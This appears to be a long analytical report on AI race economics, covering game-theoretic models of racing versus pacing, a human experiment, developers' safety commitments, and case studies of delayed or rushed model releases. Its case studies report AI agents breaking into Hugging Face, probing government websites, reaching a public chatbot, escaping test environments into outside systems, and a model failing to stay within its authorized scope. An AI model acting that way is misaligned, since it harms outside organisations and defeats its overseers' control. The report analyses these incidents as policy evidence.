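In both of these models, each firm chooses once. Real developers can watch a rival and change course, which gives them a chance to cooperate. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at the lower rate β as its rival's capability rises.

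The firms can race forever, or they can "pace", which means advancing together no faster than safety knowledge. Which of these is stable, in the sense that neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone, depends on how the danger of racing compares with two cutoffs:

Lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)

Upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

If the danger is below the lower cutoff, the firms race and can't sustain pacing. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both stable. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still stable but permanent racing isn't.

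In one of the paper's examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The danger is 0.9, which lies between them, so the firms could end up either pacing or racing. If they start level and on the safety line, pacing forever is worth 0.40 per unit of starting profit to each, and racing forever is worth about 0.345. Both prefer to pace, but neither can bring about that outcome alone. In a variant where one firm starts slightly ahead, the leader would get 0.3448 by racing throughout and 0.3396 by slowing until its rival caught up and then resuming the race. Slowing would reduce its payoff by 1.5%, so it keeps racing.

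Price competition could change α and β. If buyers pay less extra for a better model, α falls. At an α of 1.5, the cutoffs drop to 0.25 and 0.75. If the danger stays at 0.9, it is above both, so permanent racing is no longer stable. If instead a rival's progress takes more of a firm's customers, β rises. At a β of 1.5 and the original α, the cutoffs are 0.25 and 1. Two firms that race then mostly cancel out each other's gains, which makes a truce more attractive and pacing possible at lower levels of danger, but racing also remains stable at 0.9.

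Both calculations assume that the danger is the same however far the firms go beyond the safety line. If the danger grows the further they go, a firm that cares more about the near future is more likely to race. Thin margins can also do harm in this way, because a developer that has to impress investors within a year will put less weight on risks that build up over five years.

Pacing also requires firms to see what their rivals are doing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when firms can hide new capabilities until release, a long delay before release tempts them to sprint in secret and can make pacing unsustainable at intermediate levels of danger. Information about rivals has the opposite effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model because teams race only once, so seeing a close rival gives a team a reason to cut corners. When the race continues, a firm that sees its rival cheat can respond,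 and the threat of a response deters both firms from cheating.

Even when following the pacing strategy, the leader keeps racing if safety knowledge has fallen too far behind, because it would lose too much by waiting. Developing AI also costs nothing in the model, so neither firm can go bankrupt.

### How much of the race the prize explains

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the incentive to race. In its model, three developers choose what share of their computing to spend on making their AI more capable. The race starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any developer ruins all three. Otherwise, each keeps its ordinary value as a company, and one also wins a commercial prize. Finishing earlier improves a developer's odds of winning the prize but does not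 guarantee it.

Slowing down gives safety research more time, so a month's delay usually reduces the danger. Gan asks how large the reduction must be before a developer accepts the delay. He measures it in hazard, which adds up over time to a probability of catastrophe. A racing developer demands a cut in cumulative hazard of 8.3 percentage points for one month, which has three parts:

- 0.25 points because delay postpones profits (discounting).
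- 0.50 points because each developer counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates (shared hazard).
- 7.5 points because delay lowers its chance of winning the prize (the contest).

If a rule set the same pace for all three developers, only the first part would remain, because no developer would lose ground to another. The table gives Gan's estimates for each case.

| Case | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
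|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 75% |
| Prize's share of industry value halves | 8.4% | 48.7% |
| Each month of lead counts half as much | 8% | 49% |
| Each month of lead counts twice as much | 95% | 81% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 81% |
| One pace for all three | 0.06% | 6% |

Halving the prize's share has about the same effect as halving the importance of a lead, because only the product of the two matters. Halving one while doubling the other would therefore cancel out. Commoditization probably makes a lead less important as well as reducing the prize's share, since customers who can switch easily have less reason to stay with whichever developer arrived first. On this account, it weakens the race in two ways, although the effect of extra competitors could still be larger.

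The prize's share of the total value depends on how much ordinary value the developers have to lose. In the starting case, the prize is worth three times one company's ordinary value, so it makes up half of the combined value of the three companies and the prize. Halving that share would require the prize to shrink by two-thirds. If a price war instead halved the companies' ordinary value and left the prize unchanged, the share would rise to two-thirds. By Gan's formula, a developer would then require a cut of about 10.8 points to accept a month's delay, which is more than the 10.6 points at which developers in his model already race at maximum speed.

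A developer's current lead matters much less here than in *Racing to the Precipice*. By the same formula, a developer four months ahead of two level rivals gains about 2% less from another month of lead than it would if all three were level. With a year's lead, it gains about 16% less. Because the odds change this gradually, no realistic lead makes the leader feel secure, so losing one does little harm.

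These numbers are scenarios. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the importance of a lead so that developers would spend 50% of their computing on research. The model therefore can't test whether real developers race for the prize, but it does show that impatience and shared danger alone would not make them race that fast. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, the contest explains on average 44% of the gap in risk between racing and a common pace, down from 65%. The model leaves customer revenue out of a developer's payoff, so falling margins affect the race only if they change the later value of the company or the prize.

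One developer slowing down alone helps less than a common rule. If it adopts the slow common pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, since in their model a credible commitment by one firm leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals' response to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize. With three developers, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times a company's ordinary value and speed up if it is worth less. A smaller prize makes everyone less eager to race, but it also makes slowing down alone less effective.

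Gan also gives the restraint view's claim about open models a formal basis. If every developer published its discoveries at once, none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own research, so all of them would slow to the common pace. In practice, however, open releases arrive late, and developers keep some of their research private. His model also ignores foreign rivals, who could read the published work.

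### Businesses that build on a model

Competition can also make companies more careful if their own customers would notice an accident. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells several competing businesses access to its model, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice or insults someone, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add their own safety training.

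Competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. The provider may spend too little, because it can't recover in fees all the money its safety work saves the agencies. More competition doesn't always help, because it also cuts the agencies' profits, which can reduce their total spending on safety.

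Price pressure weakens the provider's bargaining power, so it captures less of the benefit in fees and does less safety training. If the usefulness of its training to the agencies grows with the square root of the amount, halving its bargaining power cuts its training by about three quarters. But as long as the agencies do some training themselves, they make up the whole difference, and the chatbots end up as safe as before.

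That reassuring result doesn't extend to the worst risks. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and considers only accidents that more training data can reduce. A travel agency has a reason to stop its chatbot insulting customers, but little reason to pay to keep the underlying model from helping a stranger make a weapon. If a provider cut that work, its customers would not do it instead. Tsoy's main model also has a single provider, so it doesn't cover providers undercutting each other.

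### An experiment on falling behind

People may not behave as any of these models assume. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes an AI race as a series of steps, in which a safe developer pays a cost and moves slowly while an unsafe one moves faster at its own risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a version of this race.

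In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), a later study of language models playing the same game, lists the payoffs. Against a safe opponent, an unsafe choice earned 2.4 points and a safe choice earned 1. Against an unsafe opponent, an unsafe choice earned 2 points and a safe choice earned 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. The winner then faced a risk of losing everything, which rose with the share of their choices that were unsafe. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser kept their points from the rounds and did not face this risk.

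Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%, and people's general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players imitated their opponents. In the fullest analyses, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were 80% to 90% higher after an opponent's unsafe choice.

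The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.048). It was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves (p = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe choice, a longer lead was associated with slightly more unsafe play, by the paper's estimate. Players also ended up ahead or behind partly because of their own earlier choices, so the pattern can't show that falling behind caused the unsafe choices.

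Every group played for the same 100 points, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a smaller prize, but the arithmetic suggests that it would matter a lot. Over nine rounds, two players who always play safe get 59 points each. A player who makes one unsafe choice against a safe opponent wins outright and, even at the 90% maximum, expects about 99 points. With a prize of 10 points, the advantage of that unsafe choice would drop from about 40 points to about 4. An experiment that varied the prize and the starting gap between players would test the two effects of cheap rivals much more directly.

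Language models are a poor substitute for real players in this game. Pham and colleagues found that models could recite the rules and still lose track of the score, and that changing only the required wording of their answers could change their choices. In races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect across models.

### Which assumptions decide the balance

If the prize is current sales, low-priced rivals have not yet made it small. Anthropic's best model still sold at a large premium over DeepSeek's in 2026, and investors valued the company highly when it listed. Prices have fallen most for older capabilities, so the value of being second may have dropped more than the value of being first. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, that would raise e, the difference in payoff between winning and losing to a rival, and make the leader less careful.

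Developers may also be racing for a lasting economic advantage from AGI, which token prices barely affect. A RAND report contrasts this outcome with one in which rivals imitate the leader and catch up, as they have with earlier technologies. A four-month gap between open and closed models fits the idea that rivals catch up. But a developer that expects a lasting advantage has a reason to race even if it makes no money on its current models. For governments, the reward for winning includes military power, and a price war would do little to change that. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that either pause or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and counts the speed at which winning brings a military advantage as part of the winner's reward.

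The models also differ on how much a lead matters. In *Racing to the Precipice*, halving the lead halves the leader's safety level, whereas in Gan's model losing a four-month lead hardly matters. This is because a team that is slightly ahead in *Racing to the Precipice* is certain to win, so even a small lead is worth defending by cutting corners on safety. In Gan's model, the odds of winning change only gradually with the size of the lead. The AI market is closer to Gan's model, since customers often use several AI systems and can switch back. But if the first developer to automate its own research could keep widening its lead, *Racing to the Precipice* would be the better guide.

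None of these models includes a company that has to raise money to survive. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues limit what firms can spend, but their firms don't have to persuade investors to keep funding them. A developer that depends on investors has a reason to hurry even when the final prize is small, because an impressive release is one of the best ways to raise the next round. If it can't raise the money, it drops out, which leaves fewer competitors and, in most of these models, a slower race.

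## Profit and lead time when a developer holds back a release

Real developers have to weigh the danger of running out of money against the danger of being overtaken. Their decisions to hold back or rush out a model give some evidence of how much each danger matters. Profit slack is the money a developer can forgo without endangering its survival or next funding round, so it determines whether the developer can afford to wait. Lead time determines whether a rival will catch up in the meantime. A company can have one without the other. In 2022 OpenAI had almost no revenue but was months ahead of everyone, while in late 2026 Anthropic had more than $100 billion and close rivals.

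### What a delay costs

Suppose a new model would earn $400 million a month in gross profit while no rival matches it, and $100 million a month once one does. Whoever releases first also keeps some customers who never switch, worth $1.2 billion over the following two years. The rival's release date is fixed. The table shows what a three-month delay would cost the developer.

| Developer's lead | Gross profit lost while waiting | Lost advantage of being first | Total cost |
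|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | $1.2 billion | None | $1.2 billion |
| One month | $600 million | $1.2 billion | $1.8 billion |
| None (a rival has already released) | $300 million | None | $300 million |

A developer loses the most money by waiting when the delay would drop it from first place. A developer with $20 billion in reserves could cover any of these losses, but one with $2 billion would use up most of its reserves in the one-month case.

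Falling prices reduce what a developer loses by delaying a release, but they also leave it with less money saved to cover the loss. If cheap rivals halve what a model earns while it is unmatched, from $400 million a month to $200 million, a three-month delay costs a developer with a four-month lead $600 million instead of $1.2 billion.

The example doesn't count existing customers who leave because the developer's current model has fallen behind. A developer with no lead could therefore lose far more than $300 million by waiting.

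The length of a developer's lead also affects how much good a delay does. If a rival with weaker safeguards will release a comparable model in a month, a three-month delay protects the public for only one month, though the developer still gains time to fix its own model. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that benchmark leads have a half-life of six to twelve months. On that estimate, a six-week delay would use up roughly 8% to 16% of a lead. PitchBook also considers customers who have built Claude into their software slow to leave, which would make a short delay cheaper than benchmark scores suggest.

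### What developers have promised about rivals

OpenAI's clause on rivals concerns how they behave. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's policy on models that could cause severe harm. When it updated the policy in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to meet four conditions:

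- Check thoroughly that the danger from AI systems in general really is different.
- Tell the public that it is changing its requirements.
- Conclude that the change would not add significantly to the chance of severe harm.
- Keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The last condition is weak if the rival has almost no safeguards, since nearly any safeguards would be more protective. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. Its leadership can reject the recommendations of its internal safety advisers, although a committee of the board oversees those decisions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, calls the policy "not much of a commitment" on how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

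OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new legal requirements, still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. But *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI began rewriting the policy in August 2026, so the clause may not survive.

Anthropic's clause depends on how close its rivals are. In 2023 the company promised to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this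 had not yet happened. According to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical Tech Trenches blog post by an engineer who uses Claude, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Three narrower commitments replaced the promise, and Anthropic kept them in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026:

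- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that "no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This applies only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make the same argument, it will delay until it at least matches their safety.
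- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic defines "highly capable" models as ones that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that contribute to a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In July it specified that it would not count AI tools that only offset a slowdown from other causes and kept progress on trend. None of the models it sold in 2026 appears to meet the definition, so the promise to delay has probably never applied.

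If AI models do reach that level, close rivals would leave the first commitment with almost no effect, because Anthropic could seldom have clear evidence that nobody else would "soon" have a similar model. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and other closed developers may be closer still. The second commitment fails if a single competitor near the frontier has poor safeguards. Cheap rivals could therefore weaken Anthropic's commitments by shortening its lead, even if it lost no money to them.

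Anthropic may still pause in circumstances where its policy does not require it to. A revision in April made this clear, and version 3.4 says the company "would strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to its managers. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on Anthropic's listing, considers whether the company's own policy, customers, computing partners, public shareholders or Long-Term Benefit Trust could still make it delay a training run. It concludes that only the trust might.

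The timing of the change does not fit well with the idea that richer developers make stronger safety promises. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic still had its pledge to pause when investors valued it at $183 billion in September 2025, and dropped the pledge in the month it raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation. The blogger does not claim that the valuation caused the change, and Anthropic explains it by pointing to rivals. Still, a lack of money is a poor explanation, given the size of that fundraising.

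### GPT-2 and GPT-4

OpenAI first held back a model on safety grounds in February 2019, when it judged GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full. It published the model in stages over the rest of the year. OpenAI was still a charity with no product to sell, so it lost little revenue from the delay.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. OpenAI said it used the time to test the model and make it safer, with help from more than 50 outside experts. No rival had a comparable model on sale. OpenAI's 2022 revenue was reportedly only about $30 million, but Microsoft agreed in January 2023 to invest billions more.

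OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-4 was less costly and less complete than it looks. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 with a weaker model, so it still had a popular product, and Microsoft was already running GPT-4 in its Bing search engine about five weeks before the official release. According to GPT-4's system card, the safety document released with the model, forecasters consulted by OpenAI suggested waiting another six months as one way to reduce the risk of speeding up an AI race. OpenAI released the model without waiting that long, even though it had a lead and a wealthy backer.

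### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to around forty companies instead of selling it to everyone because, it said, the model could find thousands of unfixed flaws in all the leading operating systems and web browsers. An unauthorised group gained access through a contractor's account on the same day, according to Tech Trenches. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that block dangerous requests. Holding back Mythos Preview therefore delayed the general release of that level of capability by about two months.

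Anthropic probably had a lead in cyber capabilities. OpenAI announced only on September 1, in *Path to Astra*, that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" cyber level, meaning it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The gap of almost five months is only a rough measure of the lead, because the companies use different tests and OpenAI may have been close well before September.

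Anthropic had raised $30 billion two months before it decided to restrict Mythos Preview, but its published results imply an operating loss of about $1.7 billion in the first quarter. Then, in the quarter when it restricted the model, its revenue more than doubled and it made an operating profit. It might have grown faster if it had put the model on general sale, but the shortage of chips described earlier makes that doubtful.

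### OpenAI's pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The following month OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Constantin reports that it also introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%.

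If that overhead applied to everything OpenAI sold, it would take 13% of gross profit at a 60% gross margin and 80% at a 20% margin, by the formula given earlier. OpenAI has published neither its current margin nor how much of its computing the monitoring covers. But it took on this cost the year after an operating loss of almost $21 billion, which suggests that it does not cut safety measures whenever money is short.

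OpenAI still began rolling out Astra on September 3, within a week of restarting the large run. The August pauses may have delayed later models more than they delayed Astra.

In September an agent in a training task got access to a public chatbot. This was one of several incidents before a wider pause, in which OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the pause came at a competitive cost. They gave no figure. They had a reason to stress that cost, because they also used the pause to argue for common standards,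 so that careful developers would not be at a disadvantage.

On September 28 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Dagens PS' *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish report, gives safety as the reason, citing the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times. Reuters' summary of the Journal's story adds that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Such a model is also a worse product, so concern for customers alone might have led OpenAI to hold it back.

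OpenAI did not have a comfortable lead when it decided to shelve the model. Six days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, which Dagens PS, citing Reuters, describes as Anthropic's answer to Astra's success. OpenAI still had Astra to sell, which was less than a month old. Its annualised revenue in late November was almost 20% below its internal target. Shelving the model may have contributed to the shortfall, but so may the July price cut and stronger competition, and nobody outside the company can separate their effects.

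OpenAI published new safeguards on November 18, nearly two months after the September pause. The safeguards include training models without an internet connection and being able to stop research models' output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). How long the pause lasted is unclear.

### Delays at Anthropic and Meta

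Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed pre-training, the long first stage of training, on a new frontier model by more than a month to better protect the model's weights, the trained parameters that would let anyone else run it, from theft. The company warned that pauses like this could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Training a frontier model can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), so theft would put a large investment at risk.

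Protecting the weights keeps a dangerous model away from criminals and hostile governments. It also protects Anthropic's margins, since a competitor with stolen weights could sell the same model without paying to train it. A company that cared only about profit might have accepted the same delay, so the delay is weak evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety.

The prospectus also disclosed that four of Anthropic's models had escaped their testing environments and entered outside computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. A partner's test setup had stayed connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic then suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments. OpenAI also stopped work after its models reached other people's systems.

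Its November delay of at least six weeks is different, since Anthropic says no incident prompted it. The company had just received $117.6 billion, so it could afford the delay, which by a rough calculation cost little in comparison. Revenue grew by $5.4 billion in the third quarter. If new models had produced all of that growth and had arrived six weeks late, the quarter's revenue would have been about $2.5 billion lower, or 2% of what Anthropic had raised.

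The delay would hurt Anthropic more if a rival used the six weeks to take the lead. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* notes that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long. But Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, had paused training and shelved a release two months earlier, which made it less likely to get far ahead during the delay and may have made it easier for Anthropic to wait.

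Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had also delayed a model, Muse, over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Meta can pay for a delay from its advertising profits. Zuckerberg implied at the same time that the industry needed no general slowdown, and a voluntary delay at his own company is a convenient example for that argument. The case adds little without the length of the delay or an estimate of lost sales.

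### Releases that went ahead

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025 is the clearest example of a developer hurrying a release. After Google's Gemini 3 won over many users, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT. OpenAI put off work on advertising, shopping tools and health agents, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. It released GPT-5.2 on December 11, about three weeks after Gemini 3. The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had asked for more time to improve the model. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the code red had helped but was not the reason for the release date.

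OpenAI had little profit slack, since it was making large losses, and no lead. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) put its share of business use of AI at 25%, behind Anthropic's 32% and down from 50% in 2023. The figures match a survey by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. To catch up with Google, OpenAI postponed advertising, one of the quickest ways to earn more from its free users, which suggests that falling behind worried it more than its losses did. The press accounts don't show that it cut safety tests. The employees reportedly asked for time to make the model better.

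In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without meeting a 2023 promise to define its fourth level of safeguards before releasing a model that needed the third. Opus 4 needed the third level, and Anthropic applied it, but the fourth did not have the detailed warning signs that Anthropic had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. When it released Opus 4, the company's costs were nearly three times its revenue, which fits the view that poorer developers are less careful. But it had revised the rule months earlier, and may have done so for unrelated reasons.

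Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down. The company said the call concerned future models able to fully automate AI research, for which current safeguards would not be enough. Its prospectus describes a continuous, overlapping series of releases as part of the business. A developer that depends on constant releases can delay one model and keep selling others. Delaying all of them would cost much more, and none of these companies has done that.

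### Which explanation fits best

| Case | Lead | Finances | What the developer gave up | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2022–23) | Months ahead | Tiny revenue, Microsoft's backing | Sales of its best model | About 7 months | Safety testing |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Behind Google | Large losses | Extra time some staff wanted | Not a delay | Denied that the code red set the date |
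| Anthropic, Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Probably ahead in cyber | First-quarter loss, $30 billion newly raised | General sales | About 2 months | Danger of misuse |
| OpenAI, training pause (August 2026) | Unclear | Large losses in 2025, no 2026 accounts | Training time | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | Safety after the Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI, training pause (September 2026) | Close rivals | As in August | Training and evaluation | Unclear | Safety and security work |
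| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Close rivals | As in August | An October release | Indefinite | Safety |
| Anthropic, delay in the prospectus (2026) | Close rivals | $131 billion on hand in October | Training time | More than a month | Theft of model weights |
| Anthropic, next model (November 2026) | Close rivals | $117.6 billion newly raised | Early training | At least 6 weeks | Higher safety standards |
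| Meta, Muse (2026) | Unclear | Large advertising profits | An earlier launch | Unclear | Safety and security |

OpenAI's record is the most useful for comparing explanations because the same company waited, hurried and then waited again. OpenAI lost money in 2022 and 2025, and there is no sign that it made a profit in 2026, so current profit can't explain why its behaviour changed. The size of its lead can explain why it held back GPT-4 but rushed to answer Gemini 3. It can't explain the pauses of 2026, when OpenAI had close rivals. The main change in 2026 was that its agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

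Money may still have mattered. OpenAI had far more revenue in 2026 than in 2025, and investors were willing to give it more money, which also counts as slack. OpenAI does not publish enough to show how many months it could have waited. A company close to missing a payment to its chip suppliers might have kept training after the same incidents.

Public incidents are the best explanation for the delays with a known trigger. They explain OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's suspension of risky training environments. They don't explain the restriction of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic imposed because of what the model could do. If Anthropic's explanation is right, they don't explain the November delay either.

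Fear of liability is hard to separate from concern about the incidents themselves, because breaking into someone's computer system can also lead to lawsuits and investigations. Governments can add to that fear. After the US government intervened over Anthropic's models in June 2026, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model because a similar order could cost it billions in revenue. OpenAI released Astra less than three months after he said this.

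OpenAI's pause in September, after an agent reached a public chatbot, was broader than its pause in August, after an agent broke into Hugging Face. The August incident did much more harm to outsiders, so it should have led to the broader pause if legal exposure were the main motive. This suggests that OpenAI was also worried about losing control of its models. The comparison is weak, though, because the Associated Press linked the September pause to other incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, and those carried more legal risk.

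Developers' own explanations for delaying a release are poor evidence of their motives. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN on AI, told the BBC that some of the public warnings about danger might be "PR and marketing" ahead of stock market listings, according to Dagens PS. Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’* reports that Anthropic told investors it believed the market would reward safe AI, but also that the returns on safety spending were unclear. A developer that expects the market to reward safety has a reason to publicise its delays.

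A prospectus creates different incentives. The State of AI notes that investors can sue over misleading statements in it. A company selling shares may also not want to appear too willing to give up profit. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic's actual caution may therefore lie somewhere between what its public statements and its prospectus suggest.

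With four possible explanations and only nine cases from three companies, almost any combination of motives could fit. The cases also aren't independent, since OpenAI and Anthropic watch each other and had similar incidents within months. None involves a small developer with thin margins and no rich backer, the kind of most concern under the squeeze view.

The record also omits delays that developers kept private and rushed releases that the press didn't discover. Outsiders know about Anthropic's month-long wait for better security because the company described it while selling shares. A private developer that waited, or decided it couldn't afford to, would have had no prospectus in which to disclose that decision.

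## Whether falling margins slow investment in more capable models

The delays in the previous section each held up one model or one training run. The restraint view is that thin margins slow the whole industry, because investors stop paying for training runs that cannot earn back their cost. The opposing argument is that having close rivals makes a company spend more, because it loses its customers if it falls behind.

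### The payback argument

A developer has to recover most of its training cost before rivals match the model and push its price down. Suppose a training run costs $4 billion and, as in the earlier example of a delayed release, the model earns a gross profit of $400 million a month until a rival matches it and $100 million a month afterwards. Suppose also that the developer replaces the model after 18 months.

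| | Twelve-month lead | Four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profit while unmatched | $4.8 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Gross profit after a rival catches up | $0.6 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Total over 18 months | $5.4 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Result after training cost | $1.4 billion gain | $1.0 billion loss |
| Time needed to recover $4 billion | 10 months | 28 months |

With the shorter lead, the developer would need 28 months to recover its money, but the model is on sale for only 18. An investor who expected this would fund a run costing up to $3.0 billion instead of $5.4 billion. By this argument, training runs would get smaller but would not stop.

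A fast-growing market could make up for a shorter lead. With a four-month lead, the $4 billion run breaks even if the unmatched model earns $650 million a month, about 63% more than in the example. Anthropic's revenue grew by far more than that, increasing fourteenfold in a year.

Falling margins also discourage investment less once they drive some developers out. If one rival gives up and a developer's lead grows from four months to eight, its model earns $4.2 billion and the training run becomes profitable again. Commoditization could then leave fewer developers at the frontier, each still training large models.

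Compute commitments delay the effect too. Suppose half of the $4 billion is rent that the developer owes anyway, on chips it has no better use for. Going ahead then costs an extra $2 billion and brings in $3.0 billion, so the developer trains the model even though the project as a whole loses money. It would stop only when it had to decide whether to sign new contracts.

### Why close rivals can raise spending

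The payback example leaves out what happens to a developer that skips a training run. Models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. This fits the payback argument's assumption that a model has only a short time to earn back its cost, but it also suggests that a developer that stopped releasing new models could lose most of its sales within months.

OpenAI had a mild version of this problem in late 2026. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal) reports that sales surged after OpenAI launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled for two months. People familiar with the matter blamed the stall largely on weak reception of its next model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI responded by preparing more models, including a set for cybersecurity.

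*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom, Blundell and colleagues, 2005) offers a general theory of when competition encourages this kind of spending. It models industries in which two firms are either level or one step apart. Suppose the leader earns $100 million a year and the follower nothing. If competition is mild, two level firms might earn $50 million each, so pulling ahead and catching up would each add $50 million a year. If competition is fierce, level firms might earn only $10 million each, so pulling ahead would add $90 million and catching up $10 million.

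Fierce competition makes firms that are level with their rivals innovate more, to escape it, and makes followers innovate less. When competition is mild, level firms have little reason to innovate and most industries stay level, so a bit more competition increases innovation overall. When competition is already fierce, one firm usually breaks away and most industries consist of a leader and a discouraged follower, so more competition reduces innovation. The relationship is called the inverted U because innovation rises and then falls as competition increases.

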